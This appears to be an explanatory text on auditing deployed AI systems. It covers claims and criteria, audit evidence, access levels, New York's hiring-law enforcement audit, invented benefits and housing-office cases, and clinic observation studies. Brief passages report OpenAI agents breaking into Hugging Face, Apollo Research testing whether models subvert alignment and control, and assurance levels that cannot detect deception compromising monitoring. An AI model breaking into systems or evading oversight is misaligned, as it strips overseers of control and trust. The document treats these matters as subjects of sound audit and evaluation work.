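# Using observation, logs and targeted tests in audits of AI systems

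## What an audit asks and what documents leave unanswered

In an audit of an AI system, someone who did not make the claims about the system checks them against stated criteria and produces a written finding. Auditing developed around company accounts. A second tradition covers management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to control things like quality or safety. Regulators, researchers and companies now borrow from both when they examine software that screens job applicants, scores defendants or assists doctors.

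An auditor usually has to examine more than a model. The deployed system consists of the model, its instructions, tools, settings and interface, and the people who use and supervise it. A developer builds the model or product and an operator puts it to use, though one organization may do both. Faults can occur in any part of the system or between parts. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 academic works followed by a survey of 128 practitioners, notes that failures can come from several components interacting, which makes it hard to know whether testing the model alone is enough.

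### Claims, criteria and evidence

In an invented example, a city benefits office uses a language model to recommend who should get housing support, and tells the public that a caseworker reviews every decision. This is a claim, meaning a statement about the system that evidence can support or contradict. "We use AI responsibly" is not a claim unless someone specifies what would count against it. Owotogbe and colleagues say a robustness claim has to name the system or component, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions and the pass mark. For example, an image classifier might have to keep a minimum accuracy on images with a stated amount of random noise. Passing that test would not show how well the classifier handles images taken in fog.

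A criterion is the requirement against which the auditor compares the evidence. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allows laws, contracts, industry standards and an organisation's own policies to be used as criteria. The choice of criterion can decide the result. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office clicks "approve" on forty recommendations in a row without opening any of the applicants' files. She has reviewed all forty if the office's rules require only a human click, but none if they define a review as opening the file before approving.

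*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, the people it wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with about the same rate of reoffending in each group. Both sides used the same data but different criteria for fairness, and they could not have decided between those criteria by collecting more data.

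ISO defines evidence as verifiable information that is relevant to the criteria. Accountants have more developed rules for evidence. Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), evidence includes information that contradicts management's assertions as well as information that supports them. Under the same standard, asking company staff whether a control works is never enough on its own to conclude that it does. A finding is the result of evaluating the evidence against the criteria.

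ISO counts an organisation's examination of itself as a "first-party" audit, alongside audits by customers and by independent bodies. An internal team can do this honestly and often knows far more than an outsider. But *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), supports using outsiders as well, because organisations may go easier on themselves. The first item on the NTIA's list of what an AI audit should cover is whether the system suits the setting in which people will use it, and whether its processes, controls and performance are "as claimed". The other items include data quality, risk reduction and disclosure. The NTIA treats the first item as sufficient for an audit that only checks claims.

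### Enough evidence, and good enough

Auditing standards put evidence to two tests, which the PCAOB calls sufficiency and appropriateness.

Sufficiency is about the quantity of evidence. The auditor needs more evidence as the risk of a wrong conclusion rises, and less corroboration as the quality of each item improves. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality. For example, if the operator picks which screenshots the auditor sees, providing five hundred of them does not make the selection more independent.

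Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, and it has two parts. One is relevance, which is how closely the evidence bears on the claim. Relevance depends on whether the procedure tests the claim directly, on timing, on the level of detail, and on the direction of the test, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the auditor of the benefits office takes the list of recorded reviews and confirms that each one happened. She will catch invented reviews but miss any decision that went out without a review, because it is not on her list. To find those decisions, she has to start from the decision letters and look for the matching reviews. Timing can also make a sample irrelevant. If the office replaced its model in June, records from March have little bearing on the new one.

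Reliability is how far the auditor can trust the evidence, given where it came from and how she got it. The PCAOB offers some rules of thumb:

- A knowledgeable source outside the company beats a purely internal one.
- What the auditor obtains directly beats what reaches her through somebody else.
- Originals beat copies and conversions.
- Records that the company produces deserve more trust when the company has working controls over them.

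The auditor should also test whether the records in that last group are accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to keep them so. That group includes nearly all the records an AI system's operator could hand over.

*Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a draft from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), would revise the international counterpart, ISA 500. It would redefine audit evidence for a digital environment and strengthen the requirements for judging relevance and reliability. The board is taking comments until December 15, 2026. It chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so AI auditors will probably still have to work out for themselves what makes a chat record reliable.

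Accountants' rules carry over fairly well to claims about an organisation. Whether the benefits office has named a responsible official is a yes-or-no matter, like whether an invoice is genuine. Claims about behaviour are harder to audit, since the same system may handle a request properly nineteen times and mishandle it on the twentieth. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore propose treating auditing as a statistical problem, in which the auditor uses observations that may be noisy or incomplete to estimate the risk that a deployed system breaks a stated constraint. That seems right for behaviour, but it is demanding for whoever writes the criteria, who must set a tolerable rate for a rule such as "The system must not give dangerous advice", even if that rate is zero.

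### What reading the file can settle

Most audits begin with documents such as policies, contracts, technical descriptions, training material and reports of earlier tests. Documents alone can settle some questions, such as whether a policy exists, when it took effect, who is responsible for it and what the operator promised to whom. They can also establish a failure without an experiment, as when a law requires an employer to post a notice and there is none.

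Documents also help auditors decide what to test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of a developer whose training data came from an unrepresentative group of people. An auditor who learns this from the development records knows which social biases to test for. Reports of the developer's own tests let her focus on what those tests missed.

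The benefits office has a written policy that a caseworker reviews every decision, but the policy does not show whether caseworkers follow it when sixty cases are waiting. A technical description does not show how the system behaves either, because it records what the designers intended, and conditions change after launch. For example, Vadlamani and colleagues note that the incoming data drift, users adapt to the system's outputs, and people find uses that nobody planned. A document can report how often the system fails only if somebody measured it. The real evidence is then the measurement, and the auditor has to ask how it was made.

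The documentation is often incomplete. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers commonly regard documentation as slow and optional, and that poor logging makes the problem worse. So if the file doesn't mention a safeguard, the safeguard may be missing, or it may work well and nobody documented it.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. Employers who use one must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

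In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of that enforcement (2024-N-6), covering July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff asked whether the city had an effective system for making employers comply, but did not test any hiring software.

On paper, there appeared to be few problems. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had received very few complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the audit, reports that the department had also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance.

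The Comptroller's staff checked those records rather than simply accepting them, as Timko and Schmidt describe in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They interviewed officials at the department, the city's technology office and its human rights commission, and read the law and the department's procedures. They examined call-centre data, looked for leads in federal discrimination cases and reviewed the same 32 companies again. They also placed test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool.

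DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the test calls went to the wrong place and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt describe one caller who was told to take her complaint to the employer she was complaining about. Most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools. The low count of complaints would be evidence of compliance only if complaints could reach the department, which had never checked whether they could.

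The second review of the 32 companies found at least 17 potential violations, while the department had found one. They concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Accountants call this kind of check reperformance, meaning that the auditor independently carries out a procedure that the organisation's staff had performed. The second review still relied largely on documents, so the case shows that the department had read them badly, not that documents are useless. By DLA Piper's account, the department had neither used its formal workbook for such reviews nor consulted the city's technology office.

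| | What the city's record showed | What the Comptroller's staff found |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Very few | 75% of test calls never reached the department |
| Review of 32 companies | 1 case of non-compliance | At least 17 potential violations |

The 17 potential violations may include several by a single company. The 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified employers with published bias audits. The group therefore leaves out any employer that ignored the law and published nothing, so 17 in 32 can't be used as a rate for the city. DLA Piper gives the share of calls that were misdirected but not the number of calls, and 75 percent of four calls would be much weaker evidence than 75 percent of a hundred.

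The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. The recommendations it rejected included research into why so few people complain. The department may be right that non-compliance is not widespread, since the Comptroller's evidence does not measure how common it is. The finding about enforcement holds either way, because the department cannot know how common non-compliance is when its complaint line mostly fails.

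The city also could never have learned from employers' posted documents whether a tool falls within the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more heavily than any other factor, or lets it override human judgement. That depends on how recruiters use the tool in their daily work. The department has now promised to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which is at least an improvement.

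### Evidence from practice

Auditors can use three kinds of evidence to learn what documents leave out. Direct observation means watching people work with the system and recording what they and the system do. Trace evidence is what use of the system leaves behind, mainly logs, which are automatic records of the system's inputs, outputs, actions and settings. A targeted test is an input or situation that the auditor builds to check for one suspected failure. The calls to 311 were targeted tests of a complaints process. The table shows what each kind of evidence can contribute to a conclusion about realistic use, meaning the mix of users, requests and conditions in the deployed system's ordinary operation.

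| Evidence | What it shows | What it cannot show | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | How people really work with the system, including steps that no record captures | What happens on other days; failures too rare to turn up during a visit | Taking watched behaviour for normal behaviour |
| Trace evidence | What went in and came out over many cases and long periods | What people thought or did away from the screen; anything the system did not record | Treating the records to hand as complete, or filtering out the cases that count |
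| Targeted tests | Whether the system fails in a situation that the auditor chose | How often that situation arises in realistic use | Reading the failure rate in the test as the failure rate in use |

The sources give grounds for the errors listed in the last column. The PCAOB warns that observation covers only the moment when it takes place, and that people may work differently because someone is watching. Vadlamani and colleagues expect large audits of deployed systems to need automatic filtering of the data, and each filter can introduce further errors. Casper and colleagues point out that results from querying a system reflect the biases of whoever designed the queries.

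The kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so one can fill gaps left by another. At the benefits office, logs might show that caseworkers approve 98 percent of the model's recommendations. That could mean the model is good or that nobody is really checking. Watching the caseworkers work for an afternoon would help auditors tell which, as would adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue.

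### Access

All of this depends on the auditor having access to the evidence. Casper and colleagues sort access into types, and their terms are now widely used.

With **black-box access**, the auditor can design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs, but cannot see how the system produced them.

**White-box access** lets an auditor inspect all of a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the intermediate values it computes from an input). The auditor can also use gradients, which show how small changes would alter the result, and train the model further.

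**Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the developer built the system and how it is used, including source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box access, where the auditor gets some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its possible next words. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights.

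Outside-the-box access is separate from the scale that runs from black-box to white-box access. An auditor may have all the documentation but no way to query the system, or the full weights but no information about who uses the product. Each combination allows her to gather different evidence. With black-box access alone, she can run targeted tests, which can prove that a failure exists but not that the system has none, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. She also cannot examine an output filter separately from the model behind it. White-box access allows stronger attacks and lets her train the model further, which can bring out harmful abilities it does not normally display.

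Casper and colleagues conclude that serious scrutiny needs both white-box and outside-the-box access. Their case for access to the weights is strong for hidden abilities, but outside-the-box access probably matters more for a claim about everyday use, because an auditor can't learn from the weights whether a caseworker opens the file. Even the outside-the-box category, which Casper and colleagues framed around development and deployment information, fits direct observation poorly, because observation requires the auditor to be in the office with the operator's permission.

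An auditor's access to a system depends largely on who the auditor is. In Vadlamani and colleagues' scheme, a company's internal teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, regulators have one or the other, and independent researchers are limited to black-box queries. Laws and access agreements can change this, but Local Law 144 mostly left access unspecified. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules require historical data for the bias audits but let the auditor or a standards body decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Under the same law, two employers can therefore post bias audits based on very different evidence. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods because readers otherwise cannot judge how much a clean result shows.

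## Turning claims into questions and choosing the evidence

Access helps auditors only if they know what they want to find out, and the claims they receive are often too vague to guide them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about the danger of humans losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled methods of measuring. More ordinary claims are easier to audit. For example, an auditor can break the vague claim "We have safeguards against wrong decisions" into questions that can be answered with evidence.

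### Four questions about a safeguard

Most claims about safety depend on some safeguard, such as a filter, a human approval or a limit on what the system can do. The auditor can ask four things about it:

1. Does the safeguard exist?
2. Does it run?
3. Does it work when it runs?
4. How often does the harm still happen?

The auditor checks whether a safeguard exists by reading the policy that describes it and then looking for it in the software's configuration.

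Logs are the main evidence of whether a safeguard is running. A company may install a filter and later switch it off, or apply it to the website but not to the phone app. If the safeguard is a human reviewer, the auditor also needs direct observation, because the auditor can't tell from a log of clicks whether the reviewer read the page before clicking.

To learn whether a safeguard works, an auditor needs targeted tests. She gives it something it should stop and sees whether it does. If the safeguard is a human check, she can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the workflow.

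Auditors need real outcomes to measure how often harm occurs, usually a sample checked against the right answers. They can't work it out from the other three questions. Harm may be rare even with a useless safeguard, because the model seldom makes the mistake. A safeguard may also catch nearly everything its designers had in mind while harm occurs in ways they didn't consider. Companies sometimes report how many requests a filter blocked, which shows that the filter runs but not how many bad requests it let through.

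Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has split up a much harder question in a similar way, namely whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align and control them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things to examine: whether training gives models an incentive for subversion, whether evaluations can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Internal use is a question about how often the harm happens, and detectability is about whether a safeguard works. The question about training is about causes and has no counterpart in the list above, so an auditor shouldn't force every claim into the same four categories.

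### An evidence plan for a housing office

In this invented example, a city housing office uses an AI assistant to draft decisions on rent support. The assistant reads the application, proposes an amount or a refusal, and writes the letter. A caseworker approves or edits the draft, and the office issues the decision. The office claims that caseworkers review every draft and that fewer than 0.1% of issued decisions are wrong.

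The auditor first defines the terms in the claims. Under the office's rules, "reviewing" a draft means opening the applicant's file and comparing it with the draft before approving. She defines a "wrong" decision as one that differs from what the rent-support rules require on the facts in the file. This excludes drafts that a caseworker corrected in time and decisions that went wrong because the applicant gave false information. Some rules leave room for judgement, so she also has to settle in advance how to count a decision on which two experienced caseworkers would disagree. Because the claimed rate is below one in a thousand, a few such cases could decide the result. She also limits both claims to decisions issued from April to September.

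| Claim | Question | Evidence to gather | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers review every draft | Does the review step exist? | Written procedure; software settings for approval | A setting that lets a draft go out without approval |
| | Does it run every time? | Issued letters, each matched to log entries for opening the file and approving; observation of several caseworkers | A letter with no matching review, or approvals before anyone opened the file |
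| | Does it work? | Seeded errors in drafts, with a block that stops any wrong letter from reaching a tenant | Nothing, under the office's definition; missed errors show that the review is weak |
| Fewer than 0.1% of issued decisions are wrong | Where does the figure come from? | The office's calculation and the records behind it | A count that leaves out whole groups of wrong decisions |
| | How often do wrong decisions go out? | A random sample of all issued decisions, which experts decide again from the file without seeing the original outcome | An error rate of 0.1% or more, after allowing for chance |
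| | What causes the errors? | Targeted tests on the kinds of application that went wrong | Nothing directly; the cause helps her look for more errors |

The auditor would do well to ask where the 0.1% figure came from before spending money on the sample. Suppose the office counted successful appeals. Many tenants whom it wrongly refused will never appeal, and those who received too much have no reason to. The 0.1% would then accurately measure successful appeals but miss many wrong decisions. The auditor still needs the sample to find the real error rate, and measuring a rate this low takes a large sample.

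If caseworkers open every file but miss half the seeded errors, the office's claim about review is still true by the office's own criterion. The written finding should say so, and should also say that the review catches only half of those errors. An auditor who calls the claim false has replaced the office's criterion with her own.

### The order of work

A sensible default is to observe first, go to the logs next, test after that, and then return to the logs.

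Observation often raises questions that the auditor would not have thought of. Suppose she spends a morning beside a caseworker and sees him retype the income figure on two drafts. He explains that the assistant tends to miss the second payslip when a tenant has two jobs, a problem the office's documents don't mention.

Two drafts in one morning don't show how common the problem is, so she counts the applications with more than one payslip in the six months of logs. She may also find that caseworkers edit the drafts for these applications more often than other drafts. But tenants with two jobs may also have irregular hours or a recent move that complicates their files, so she can't yet conclude that the extra payslips cause the edits.

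To find the cause, she needs to test pairs of applications that are identical except that one splits the same income across two payslips. She runs each pair several times because the assistant's drafts may vary. If the drafts with two payslips go wrong much more often, splitting the income is the cause. Then she goes back to the logs to find out how many decisions on real applications with two payslips went out with the wrong income. She can't learn this from the test, because caseworkers like the one she watched catch some of the mistakes.

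The auditor may have good reasons to use a different order. If she worries that her visit will put people on their best behaviour, she should secure the logs first, to get a record of how the office worked before anyone knew she was coming. Logs should also come first for AI agents that run overnight, when no staff are there to observe. Tests should come first when a failure would be serious but too rare to turn up in a visit or a sample, for instance if the assistant could put one tenant's medical details into another tenant's letter. An auditor with only black-box access may be able to use only tests.

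Starting with observation also has a drawback, because what the auditor happens to see first can steer the rest of the audit. She can limit this by drawing part of her sample at random, regardless of any leads she has picked up.

In practice the stages probably overlap. The evaluator METR plans to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description, in which METR sets its own priorities and moves back and forth between searches, analyses and experiments meant to bring out the misbehaviour.

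### Fixing what is under audit

The observations, logs and tests have to concern the same system, and a shared product name doesn't guarantee that. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model that make audit results outdated. An operator can keep the same model but quickly change its filters, memory or search sources, or the rules that route requests between models, sometimes for only some users.

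For the housing office, the auditor would write down:

- the exact model version, since a supplier can attach the same product name to a newer model;
- the full text of the instructions, in a dated copy;
- the tools the assistant can use and the data it looks up, such as the current table of rent limits;
- the settings, including filters and approval rules;
- the dates that the records cover, and the date of every change within them.

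She then has to check that this description matches the system in use. She can run the same harmless applications through the test copy and the live system at the start and end of the audit, and compare the drafts. Identical versions can produce different wording, so she compares the amounts and reasons over several runs.

Without these checks, she may test a copy that differs from the system the office uses. A copy with last year's rent limits would produce errors that no tenant encounters, and one with a newer filter might pass every test while the office's older version keeps making mistakes. She may also waste weeks trying to explain why her tests and the logs disagree.

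Outsiders can also miss problems when they test only the version that a company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) discusses how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that tests on the final version could not have caught this incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but I can't find a flaw in its point about timing.

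Brundage and colleagues call a wider version of this mistake "portfolio blindness". A developer may run research models, previews for partners and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An audit can be right about the flagship product and still mislead readers about the company. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change, though they admit that nobody has agreed how large a change should make a finding lapse.

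### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below it, plus more.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several model versions; the models' written reasoning; safety filters that she can switch on and off; some non-public information about the system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
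| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; detailed logs; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; short-notice visits; several independent teams | Entirely new evasion methods; compromised hardware supply chains |

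For claims about everyday use, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 she draws her conclusions from direct evidence and confirms that the model she examines is the one in use.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. The levels are mostly based on how much access and time auditors have, so a careless auditor could have AAL-2 access for months and still draw a bad sample.

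### The access agreements of 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

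The redaction terms were looser in an assessment that METR carried out at Anthropic between August and October, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), part of the same work, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its main report.

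A committee of British MPs then asked for the full version. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4, citing commercial sensitivity, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. That seems a reasonable compromise. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest redacted reports for the public and full ones for boards and, in some cases, regulators.

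OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. OpenAI limits each assessor's access to what the two agree its evaluation needs. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to consulting than to an audit.

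Under the publication terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

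Asking for some corroboration is reasonable, since accountants don't rely on staff interviews alone either. But an employee may be the only available source on whether a safeguard was actually running, and in that case OpenAI decides whether the public hears the details.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. By December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

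### Audits by pledge and by law

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on December 6 that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

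The companies' minimum internal standards for safety controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so an auditor could start work a month before the criteria exist. No one can yet check a claim like "Monitor model safety". One planned control is more specific. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that this control should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could ask all four questions about that control once each company has defined "unexpected".

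The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which it classes as "very large", to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out how auditors should do the work. They must reach a reasonable level of assurance, which is high but not absolute. The regulation provides for two main kinds of procedure. In "substantive analytical procedures", auditors analyse information to judge whether the platform complied. "Tests" are measurements, experiments and other checks, including checks of algorithmic systems. If a platform promises to act on reports of illegal content, an auditor might analyse six months of handling records and also submit reports to see how the platform handles them.

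## Watching people use the system

The housing office claims that caseworkers review every draft. That claim is about what its staff do, so an auditor has to watch them work as well as read the office's policies, analyse its logs and test its software. Much AI evaluation is done without meeting the people who use the system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), a review of 58 works on auditing the connections within and around AI systems, cites a count in which more than 57% of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3% target the full system.

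### Four ways to watch

In a guided walkthrough, a user shows the auditor how he does a task and explains each step. It takes an hour or two and suits the start of an audit, when the auditor doesn't yet know the screens or the order of the work. Because the user is giving a demonstration, the auditor will mostly see the official way of doing the job.

Shadowing means sitting with people while they do their ordinary work, ideally for whole shifts. It is usually the best way to find out what staff do in practice, because the auditor also sees the phone calls, the queue and the shortcuts. But it can take many hours to observe very few events. For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* of facial recognition, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed one ten-hour deployment in which the system raised a single alert.

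With screen recording, software captures the user's screen while they work, and the user comments aloud at the time or later while watching the recording. This is useful when the work goes too fast for notes, when people work from home, or when two auditors need to judge the same event. Talking aloud can slow people down and make them more careful, so an auditor who wants to time a review should let the caseworker work in silence and ask him to comment afterwards. The recordings would also contain tenants' incomes and medical details, so she and the office need to agree on who will store them and for how long.

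In a controlled study, researchers recruit people and give them set tasks with known answers, often with a comparison group that doesn't use the system. Auditors can use this method when they need to measure an effect or identify its cause. It also suits situations that would be wrong to watch in real life, such as a person with chest pain typing questions into a chatbot at night. The drawback is that participants are only acting out the situation.

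### Planning and recording a visit

A manager may offer the auditor his best team on a quiet day. She should ask for the full rota and choose the shifts herself, covering conditions likely to change how people work. At the housing office these might be the Monday backlog, the last hour before a deadline, newly hired staff and the branch with the slow network. Within each group she can pick shifts and people at random. Six visits are too few to be statistically representative however she picks them, so I would favour covering a variety of conditions over matching how often each one occurs.

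She also has to decide what counts as one event. Here it is one draft, from when it appears on the caseworker's screen until he approves it, edits it or puts it aside.

Two awkward questions are easier to settle before the auditor's first visit. The first is what she will do if she sees a caseworker about to send a wrong refusal. If she says nothing, she avoids influencing the work she is observing, but a tenant may lose his home. A sensible rule is to let the caseworker finish, tell a supervisor before the letter is sent, and record that she did so. The second is whether managers will see the names of the people she observes, because people who fear discipline will hide the shortcuts she came to see.

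Her recording sheet should keep what she saw apart from what she concluded:

| Time | Seen or heard | Inferred | To ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:42 | Opens the file, goes straight to the payslips, changes weekly income from £410 to £455, approves | He expects the assistant to miss a second payslip | What made you look there? |
| 10:47 | File stays closed; approves after six seconds | He did not review this draft | Had you seen this application before? |
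| 10:51 | Opens the file and talks on the phone for 20 seconds; approves | He did not compare the file with the draft | What did you check? |

Keeping the note of what happened separate from the inference matters most in the second row. The caseworker may have read that file the previous afternoon and gone back to the draft after a phone call. The inference would then be wrong, but the note of what happened at 10:47 would still be accurate.

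For at least some of the visits, two observers should record the same events without conferring and then measure how often they agree. The plain percentage can mislead. When Davis and colleagues screened documents for their review, the reviewers agreed on 82% of the first 50. How good such a figure is depends on how common each answer was. Suppose two observers each mark 90% of approvals as "reviewed". Even if they handed out those marks at random, they would agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of cases. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

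κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, 82% agreement gives a kappa of zero, meaning that the observers agreed no more often than they would by chance. If each had marked half the approvals as reviewed, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 82% would give a kappa of 0.64. A low kappa often means that the definition is vague. For example, the observers may disagree about whether a glance at the file counts as a review, and they should settle that before recording more observations.

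Interviews work best on the same day as the observation and when they focus on specific moments. An auditor who says, "At 10:47 you approved this one with the file closed. What did you already know about it?" will probably get a more useful answer than one who asks, "Do you always check the file?" The caseworker might explain that files take a minute to load, and the auditor could then time this herself.

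### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, a process that took up to ten weeks. Google Health had built a system that could detect the condition with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

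For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using the system. The fieldwork lasted eight months, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Several of the researchers worked for Google, which developed the system, but an independent auditor could use the same method.

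The system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had set it to reject any photograph below a minimum quality to protect its accuracy, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing the photographs. The system also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day when people had been waiting since six in the morning.

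The laboratory figure showed how accurately the system read images that were good enough to grade, but not how many patients would get an answer. A stricter quality threshold could raise the accuracy while helping fewer people. Through interviews, Beede and colleagues also found a use that no accuracy test would have revealed. Some nurses hoped to use the results as proof of their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss.

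The team carried out this work alongside a trial of the system's accuracy. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later published such a trial, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), covering 7,651 patients in Thailand's national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease, and specialists re-read every image as a precaution. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons including disease and ungradable images. An auditor could not tell from the accuracy figure alone how many patients were referred because their images were ungradable.

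Google Research now says that patients in its screening partnerships can get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes, but fitting such tools into a health service can still be hard. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a project to bring AI eye screening to Pacific peoples in New Zealand. The project was not straightforward, though many people had thought it would be.

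### Facial recognition in London

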